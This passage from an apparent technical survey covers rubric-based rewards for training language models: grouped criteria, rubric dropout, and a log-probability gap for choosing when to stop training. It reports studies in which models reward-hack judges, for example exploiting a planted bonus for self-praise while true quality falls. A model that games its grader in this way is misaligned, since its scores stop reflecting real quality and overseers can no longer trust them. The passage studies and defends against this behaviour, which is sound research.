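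The paper attributes most of the damage to the weighted sum. Every criterion pays a fixed amount however hard it is to meet, so a generator can make up for a missed decision with easy additions, such as a reminder to drink water. The remedy puts related criteria into groups and pays for a group only if the answer meets all of them:

reward = sum of the weights of fully met groups / sum of all weights.

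In the earlier rubric for complaint letters, suppose the right remedy (weight 4) and a clear request with a date (weight 3) form one group, which earns its 7 points only when both are present. The firm letter, which demands a refund the shop no longer owes, then drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and the plain letter keeps its 1.0. The incentive also shifts toward finding the right remedy. If the generator finds it only 10% of the time, adding a date earns 0.7 points out of 10 on average, down from 3. Finding the remedy when the date is already there earns 7.

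Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the ordinary sum and 54.1 for the untrained model. Its rubric score was also slightly higher than the ordinary sum's. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made no difference, so verbosity alone wasn't the problem. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that some aspects of quality declined as the total rose, and had candidates compete on each aspect separately.

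The damage depends on the subject. For creative writing, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained on the ordinary sum to the untrained one. For science, one judge preferred the trained model in about 99% of comparisons, while the other preferred the untrained model in 90%. Because judges without a rubric can disagree this sharply, their preference is weaker evidence than a known answer or a careful human rating.

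Some gains from rubrics hold up in such a comparison. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to find documents, using a rubric that drew on specialists' knowledge. Two judges from different model families then rated the resulting answers without the rubric, comparing them with correct answers, and confirmed the improvement. The correct answers gave these judges information that the training judge's score could not provide.

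### Changing the rubric before the generator can exploit it

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a weakness in a judge to see how a generator finds it, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or praise for itself, and also tracked the score without the bonus. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and task. The total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training on health questions without a planted bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

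The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on quality also made the feature more common. This suggests that a judge's preference for something loosely connected to quality, such as length or tidy headings, may be more dangerous than a preference for an arbitrary feature that the generator rarely produces.

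A fixed rubric gives the generator hundreds of training steps to find features that raise its score without improving the output. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues make the target less predictable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scores all candidates for a request on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. An opening summary in bullet points may satisfy "well organised" on every request, but it now raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

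In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of test questions. Without dropout, Claude's medical score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions.

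This table shows the 8B model's best scores from Claude, followed by its average scores over steps 400 to 600. The last column shows the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected over those same steps.

| Subject and criteria left out | Best score | Average late score | Unearned credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
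| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout, and more than a quarter of the criteria received unearned credit. On medical questions, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than leaving out none, perhaps because too few remained to describe a good answer. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

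Dropout is less effective when a rubric repeats itself. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are absent only 25% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping them together raises this to 50%. Grouped dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size.

The best scores with and without dropout are close, especially in medicine, so stopping at the right time would achieve much of the same benefit. The training judge's score can't identify that time because it keeps rising. Claude's can, but grading with Claude costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. The model in training writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then measures how likely the same model would be to write them without it:

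gap = average over the answers' tokens of [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request, rubric)].

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric as it would with it. In the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The gap can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because a model that has fully learned one also has a gap near zero.
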